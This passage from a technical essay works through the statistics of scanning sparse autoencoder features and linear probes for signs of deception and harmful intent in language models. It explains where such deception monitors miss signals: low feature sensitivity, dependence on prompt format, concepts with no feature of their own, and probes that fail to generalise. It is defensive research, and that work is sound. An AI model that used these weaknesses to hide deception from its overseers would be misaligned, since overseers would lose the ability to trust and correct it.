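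A limit on the number of misses is more useful, and Bartroff provides one that mirrors the k-FWER. For example, a team could require at most a 20% chance of missing 30 or more features with effects of at least 0.3. If the team tests features on pairs of one deceptive and one honest prompt, and the data are normal with known variance, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 380 pairs for an unrelated feature to become the first one accepted as unrelated. Covering effects as small as 0.15 would take about 1,530 pairs. A team that runs out of prompts before a feature reaches either boundary loses the guarantee on misses.

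### Filtering, and what it throws away

Testing fewer features raises the p-value thresholds, so a team can gain power by dropping unpromising features before it tests anything. The p-values of unrelated features must remain valid among the features that pass the filter. A filter based on separate prompts meets this condition if the test prompts are independent of them. A filter based on overall firing rate on the test prompts also meets it in an exact permutation test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change how often any feature fires.

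A team can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose it keeps only features that fire on at least 20 of its 500 deceptive prompts. A feature unrelated to deception that fires on 30 of all 1,000 prompts passes this filter only if at least 20 of those 30 are deceptive. This happens by chance about 5% of the time, so every such feature that passes has a p-value of about 0.05 or less.

Even a valid filter brings only a modest gain, and it may discard the feature the team is looking for. Cutting the dictionary from 32,768 features to 2,000 lowers the number of prompts needed to reach Holm's first threshold from 674 to 533 per group. With 2,000 prompts in each group, a feature that fires on 20 deceptive prompts and no honest ones has a one-sided p-value of about 9×10⁻⁷, which passes Holm's first threshold without any filter. A filter that requires a feature to fire on at least 1% of all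 prompts, or 40 of the 4,000, would remove it.

A lower cut-off of 18 prompts avoids this loss. A feature that fires on fewer than 18 of these prompts can't have a p-value below about 7×10⁻⁶, however one-sided its pattern. If no more than 7,000 features fire on 18 or more prompts, Holm's first threshold for those features is at least 7.1×10⁻⁶, so the filter removes almost no features that the test could have detected.

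Researchers often filter much more heavily. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. The two filters together removed 51% of the features in dictionaries of about 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of about a million. Tian, Tian and Hu acknowledge that they may have missed important rare features.

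In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns only from safe text. One version keeps the features that fire most often on safe text, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster of safe inputs. A feature that fires only on dangerous requests can't be selected ahead of features that are common in safe text. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94 on six models, because dangerous inputs also disturb the common features. Supervised probes reached 0.97 to 0.99.

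### Weights, groups and second samples

A team can favour some features without discarding the rest. Without using the test results, it gives each feature a weight w_i, with an average of 1, and flags the feature if its p-value is at most w_i·α/s. The expected number of spurious flags is then at most the sum of these thresholds, which is α, so the FWER is at most α under any dependence. This argument covers Bonferroni's correction, but the other procedures need their own proofs because p_i/w_i is not a valid p-value when w_i is above 1.

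Suppose 1,000 features have descriptions that mention lying or concealment, and the team gives each of these a weight of 16 and every other feature a weight of 0.53. Detecting a favoured feature with an effect of 0.3 then takes 534 prompts per group instead of 674, while detecting any other feature with that effect takes 707. Weighting seems better for a safety scan than testing only the favoured features, which would take slightly fewer prompts but would miss any deception feature with a misleading description.

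Testing features in groups can greatly reduce or increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose a team sorts the dictionary into 3,277 groups of about ten features, without using the labels, and tests the average standardised activation of each group. If all ten features in a group have an effect of 0.3 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging cancels much of the noise, and 156 prompts in each set are enough to meet Holm's first threshold. If only one of the ten is related to deception, averaging dilutes its effect, and the team needs about 15,600 prompts in each set.

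Screening on one sample and confirming on another keeps the p-values valid, as described earlier, but a real feature has to pass both stages. With 674 prompts per group, a team has 80% power in a single pass. If it instead uses half the prompts to pick the 100 features with the highest z-scores and the other half to test those 100, a real feature has an 88% chance of making the shortlist and a 73% chance of passing the test, so overall power falls to 64%. Two stages are useful when the confirming test takes extra work for each feature, as ablation does, or when the team wants to confirm flagged features on prompts from a different source.

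### A feature that fires on only some lies

More prompts can't fix a dictionary that represents the concept badly. Tian and colleagues measured one form of this problem, which they call low sensitivity. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten also activated it.

In a dictionary of about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Poor quality in the new texts did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Larger dictionaries did worse, with an average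 sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

These scores probably overstate how well a deception scan would do, because they compare each feature with its own examples. A feature for lies about money could score 1 and still miss all lies about other subjects.

Feature activations also depend on how a request is presented. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) presented the same requests with small edits, irrelevant context or a different format. In all 27 dictionaries tested, changing the context or format shifted activations more than small edits did. They picked the most affected features on some variants and checked them on others, where 95% of the responses went in the expected direction, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. A scan that uses only one prompt format could therefore miss features that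 respond to deception in another.

Low sensitivity also makes a feature harder to detect. If a feature fires on only half of the deceptive prompts it should, the difference between the averages halves, and the team needs roughly four times as many prompts to detect it. Flagging the feature shows that it is related to deception, but a monitor built on it would still miss the other half of those prompts.

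### A concept with no feature of its own

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes training a general dictionary further on 51 public sources of safety data. On one set of prompts, the number of safety features rose from 54,390 to 58,729, and 11,776 of the 58,729 had not counted as safety features before. Most of these concerned harmful topics such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes. This suggests gaps in the original dictionary, although other features may already have represented some of the topics.

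A concept can also be spread over so many features that none stands out. Suppose 100 independent features each have an effect of 0.3. Their sum has an effect of 3, because the signal grows with the number of features and the noise grows only with its square root. The sum separates deceptive from honest prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, while each feature alone scores 0.58. With 137 prompts per group, Holm's procedure would flag one or two of the 100 features on average. A probe that had learned to add the features up would show a clear difference between the groups on a handful of test prompts.

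*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar result. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' validation tests for that property.

### Do probes find what features miss?

Probes have mostly done better than features in comparisons on language models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared features with probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts. They trained on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested on others. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. A single feature could not even fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

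The dictionary lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's AUROC on new data was 0.048 lower. They suggest that the dictionary may lack some directions, but also that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between features and probes.

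Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on 113 classification tasks. They picked features by how much their averages differed between groups on training prompts, fitted a probe to those features, and added it to a set of five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the feature-based probe for 14 tasks, and the average result on held-out prompts got slightly worse. Adding the probe brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either.

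Deception is harder to detect with either features or raw activations, which did about equally well in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. In that paper, simple probes trained on one collection of lies had AUROCs of only 0.31 to 0.67 on four other datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception, scored 0.61 to 0.92. The main obstacle there was the choice of training lies rather than the dictionary.

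Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the signal that carries over between datasets lies in several directions. Their probe, trained on role-play, scored 0.61, 0.71 and 0.87 on three other deception datasets. When they restricted it to between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, the two lowest scores rose to about 0.83 and 0.93. They chose those directions using labelled examples from the new datasets, so the gains show what is possible rather than what a team could expect.

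Features are still easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate on features than on raw activations, but the probe on features relied on a handful of them with large weights. Smith and colleagues found by using features that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks.

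A team can add probes to the scan in case the dictionary has no clear feature for the concept. Testing ten probes, trained on other prompts, at 0.0025 each uses half of an α of 0.05. With the other half left for the features, a single feature with an effect of 0.3 needs 709 prompts per group at Holm's first threshold instead of 674, which seems a small increase for the added protection.

### What a missed feature is worth

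How strict a threshold should be depends on how harmful it is to miss a real feature compared with flagging a spurious one. Suppose again that 300 features are related to deception, each with an effect of 0.3, and that the team has 476 prompts per group. The last column of the table gives the number of extra spurious flags per extra real feature found, compared with the row above.

| p-value threshold | Real features found | Real features missed | Spurious flags expected | Price of one more real feature |
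|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10⁻⁶ (Holm, first flag) | 145 | 155 | 0.05 | |
| 7.6×10⁻⁵ (k-FWER, k = 50) | 240 | 60 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 281 | 19 | 32 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 300 | fewer than 1 | 1,623 | 87 |

Moving from Holm's threshold to the k-FWER threshold finds 95 more real features and adds only two or three spurious flags. The threshold of 0.001 is also easy to justify if an automated ablation test can check a flag in a few minutes. The last step makes sense only if missing one real feature is worse than checking 87 spurious flags. The number of spurious flags per additional real feature depends on how common real features are. If only three features were related to deception, this number would be a hundred times higher at each step, and even the threshold of 0.001 would add about 70 spurious flags per additional real feature.

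The case for strict control is strongest when a flag leads directly to an expensive or harmful action, such as delaying a release or suppressing a feature in a deployed model. Suppressing an unrelated feature could damage useful behaviour, and the mistake may go unnoticed if the team never tests the flag again.

Errors also do more harm once a flagged feature or probe is used as a monitor, because the monitor runs on every prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, and that a decision threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. If a service received a million prompts a day and 1% were benign but sounded harmful, such a probe would raise 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms a day from those prompts alone. Even perfect control of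 spurious flags would not have prevented these alarms, because the probes were related to harmful requests.

A safety team usually faces both situations in turn. When the team is first choosing which features to study, a lenient threshold such as k-FWER control with k = 50 is the better default, because the team won't re-examine the features it misses. Before the team takes a major action based on a flag, it should require the feature to pass a strict test on new prompts.
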